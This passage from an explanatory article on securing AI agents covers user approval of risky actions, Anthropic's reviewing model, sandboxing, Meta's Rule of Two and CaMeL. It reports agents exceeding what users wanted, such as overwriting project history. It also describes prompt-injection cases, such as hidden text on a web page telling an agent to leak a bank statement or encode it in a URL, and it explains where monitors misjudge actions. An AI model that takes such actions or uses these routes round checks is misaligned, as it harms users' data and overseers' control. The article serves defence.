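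For a second group, a model decided which actions needed the user's approval. It correctly referred all seven excessive actions to the participants, who approved 46.1% of them. A reviewer that identifies every excessive action may therefore still fail to prevent them if the person making the final decision sees no reason to refuse.

A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They blocked only 39.6% of excessive actions, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of those they were asked about. They received fewer prompts than the first group but approved a larger share, so tiredness alone can't explain bad approvals. These results come from a short simulation in which nobody could lose real money or messages, and Yan assigned the last recruits only to the third group.

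**User attention.** People using Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate alone is weak evidence of inattention. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

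The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, which it used to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check. Still, the drop within sessions fits what practitioners reported in *Let the Agent Do It?*, where repeated approval could reflect fatigue or delivery pressure.

Confirmation reduces the risk of some actions but does not eliminate it. It is most useful for rare, irreversible calls that can be described in a one-sentence question, such as "Delete all 40 items on groceries?" It is least useful when the user is asked to confirm every step of a long task.

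### A second model as the reviewer

Anthropic's automatic check is a separate model that judges each risky tool call before it runs. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the checking model reads the user's messages and the tool calls, but not the tool results or the explanations written by the model making the calls. A hidden instruction on a web page therefore never reaches the checking model directly, and the calling model's explanations cannot lead it to approve a bad command.

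The check blocked 89% of the commands that had fooled most of the testers. An earlier version of the check missed 17% of a harder set of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In those misses, it usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who said "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a program) had not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic admits that people who review every action carefully might be worse off with the check. Few people seem to do that for long, so the check suits routine work better than changes to important systems.

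Such a reviewer also makes hidden instructions less effective. In tests that Anthropic commissioned, OpenAI's comparable review mode for Codex reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. Switching a tool off in the host is more reliable because the tool then cannot run, while a model reviewing calls can misjudge them.

### Isolation

Isolation limits what a program can reach once it is running. For example, when OpenAI announced its code interpreter in 2023, it described a firewalled environment with temporary disk space, resource limits and no internet access. A user could upload a spreadsheet, have the model analyse it and download the result. A harmful program written by the model could damage the uploaded copy but could not send it to anyone or open the user's other files.

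This protection covered only the interpreter. Its output went into the model's context, and the model could then copy a figure from the spreadsheet into a call to another plugin. Without network access, the interpreter also couldn't do some useful work, such as downloading current exchange rates for the spreadsheet. Hugging Face faced similar tradeoffs with the interpreter and sandboxes for its code agents.

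**Embedded pages.** A plugin can also show a small web page, called a widget, inside the conversation, such as a to-do list with boxes to tick. According to OpenAI's *Security & Privacy*, ChatGPT runs widgets in an isolated frame with a content security policy, a set of rules that tells the browser which addresses a page may contact. The widget can't read the user's clipboard, and by default it can contact only the servers the provider declared.

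A provider may embed another page inside the widget, such as its full list editor. The widget's policy controls which page can load there, but the embedded page has its own policy, so the widget's list of permitted addresses does not restrict what that page contacts. OpenAI therefore requires the provider to justify each embedded page and say who controls it.

A widget can also send the model a short message, such as a list of the items the user has ticked, that does not appear in the conversation. OpenAI calls this a whisper and treats it as untrusted. A whisper cannot run a tool itself, but a user who reads only the conversation would not know what the widget had sent.

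**Local servers.** A local MCP server can have far more access than a widget, since the path rules in Agent Plugins do not sandbox it. The rules also do not cover its startup arguments. The to-do company's local server receives `--file` and the path of its data file. A dishonest provider could replace that path with the path of the user's tax return, and the host is not allowed to reject the argument by treating it as a package path. The provider could also put the path in the program's code, where it would not appear in any setting. Hosts may also pass the server environment variables, where developers often keep secret keys.

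The host or the user has to add a sandbox to confine the to-do server. For example, the server could run in a container that includes only its data folder and has no network connection. It could then steal only the lists, and could send them out only through the results it returns to the model. A server that synchronises lists with a phone needs a network connection, so its user would have to allow connections to the company's address and accept that the company receives the lists.

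### Avoiding dangerous combinations

Separate limits on each tool can fail to prevent a danger that arises when the model uses several together. Suppose Sam emails the user about a restaurant, and the user asks the chatbot to find the restaurant's name in the email, check when it opens on Friday and reply to Sam. The model needs tools to read mail, look at web pages and send mail. The restaurant's page contains hidden instructions to send the user's latest bank statement to a stranger.

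All three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta are present: private data in the mailbox, untrusted text on the page, and a way to communicate with outsiders. The user might notice the stranger's address in a confirmation prompt, and a rule that limits mail to known contacts would block the message. But if the web tool can open any URL, the attacker can instead have the model request one that contains details from the statement.

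In October 2025 Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned a similar idea into a rule, using an email assistant as its example. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes something or communicates externally.

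C in Meta's rule is broader than the third part of Willison's trifecta. It also covers actions that reveal nothing to anyone, such as a chatbot deleting the user's mail because of instructions in hidden text.

The restaurant request has all three properties, so the host has to remove one. It could remove B by opening a new session without the mailbox, where the user types the restaurant's name and gets the opening hours. The model could not leak the bank statement in that session, even if it followed the hidden text. To remove C, the host would have to block outgoing mail and live web requests, let the model search a stored copy of the web, and leave the user to send the reply. To remove A, it would have to block web pages and allow only mail from trusted senders. The chatbot could then read Sam's email but not check the opening hours. In each case the user has to do part of the work by hand.

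A more flexible host could leave every tool on until the model reads something untrusted, then block outgoing messages. A reader of Willison's newsletter proposed this, according to Model Context Protocol. In this example, the block would stop the theft, but it would also stop the reply to Sam, because the model has to read the web page before replying.

If a task needs all three properties, Meta's rule calls for supervision such as human approval, as summarised in Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*. The user's attention is then the last defence for the tasks that are most dangerous under the rule.

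Two properties can also be enough to cause harm. A diagram described in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) labels every pair "Safe", but false opening hours on a web page could mislead a chatbot that has only property A. The rule itself is worded more narrowly, only as a way to avoid the highest-impact consequences. It also applies to one session at a time. If hidden text gets the model to save an instruction as a to-do item, the model may read it in a later session with different tools.

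### Planning before reading

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) allows all three properties in one session but keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. It builds on Willison's Dual LLM pattern of 2023, which splits the work between two models. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, a privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan in restricted Python. A quarantined model reads emails and web pages but cannot call tools. For the restaurant request, a simplified plan might be:

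```python
mail = find_email(sender="Sam", topic="restaurant")
place = extract(mail, "name of the restaurant")
page = search_web(place + " opening hours")
hours = extract(page, "opening hours on Friday")
send_email(to=mail.sender, body="Friday hours: " + hours)
```

The `extract` steps use the quarantined model. When it reads the hidden text, the plan already exists and contains no step that opens the bank statement. At worst, the text changes the value of `hours`, so Sam might receive the wrong time or a misleading sentence, but not the statement.

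The split alone would not protect every argument. Suppose Sam had asked for the reply to go to a second address given in the email. The plan would extract that address, and someone who had tampered with the email could replace it without changing the plan. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from. Before `send_email` runs, the program that carries out the plan applies a policy, written as a Python function. This policy could block any recipient whose address came from the body of an email.

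The search also needs a policy, because it sends the restaurant's name from private mail to a search company. That is harmless here, but looking up a diagnosis from Sam's email would be more serious. Somebody has to decide which flows to permit, and a policy that is too strict will block ordinary requests.

### Protection gained and usefulness lost

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL protected agents much better than simpler defences on AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks and attacks, with a comparatively modest loss of usefulness. The simpler defences included limiting the available tools, marking untrusted text and repeating the user's request after that text.

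*The Framing Gap* (2026) tested the basic split between planner and reader, without CaMeL's full system for tracking values. It ran 210 attacks that tried to leak data from a system using Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. None succeeded, including 80 that disguised the request and 30 that used an encoding held back for the final test. The attacks failed because the planner never sees the text that carries them. The result should therefore also hold for stronger attackers, unlike the success rates of defences that rely on a model's judgement.

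In the same test, the model kept 90% of its usefulness, but that figure comes from only ten web pages, nine of which it summarised correctly. Summarising a page is also an easy case, since the plan is the same whatever the page contains. *The Framing Gap* notes that CaMeL's developers reported substantially larger losses on tasks where the next step depends on what the model reads. A list of permitted destinations also stopped every leak, but it blocked legitimate traffic to other sites.

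A host can give the model more freedom if it accepts a weaker guarantee. Hossain and colleagues also built a monitor that lets the agent plan as it goes and records which data went into each file the agent makes. In the auditor's case, this record would show that the file contained raw invoices, which its name did not reveal. The monitor detected 89.2% of 120 forbidden steps. When it could block them, one agent carried out 5.0% of harmful effects, down from 43.3%, and did slightly worse on harmless tasks.

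Other follow-ups try to make CaMeL more practical. CaMeL applies its policies at each tool call, so it could send one email and then stop before a second that the task also required. *CaMeLoT* adds a way to verify a plan before it runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* addresses systems in which several agents work together, and predicts that CaMeL will lose less usefulness as models get better at writing plans.

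Better planning will not help with every request. When OpenAI launched Atlas, the company's head of information security contrasted adding ingredients to a shopping cart with "review my emails and take whatever actions are needed". CaMeL could plan the shopping in advance, but the actions needed for the second request depend on what the emails contain. A host that keeps the emails from the planner can therefore at most summarise them and ask the user what to do.
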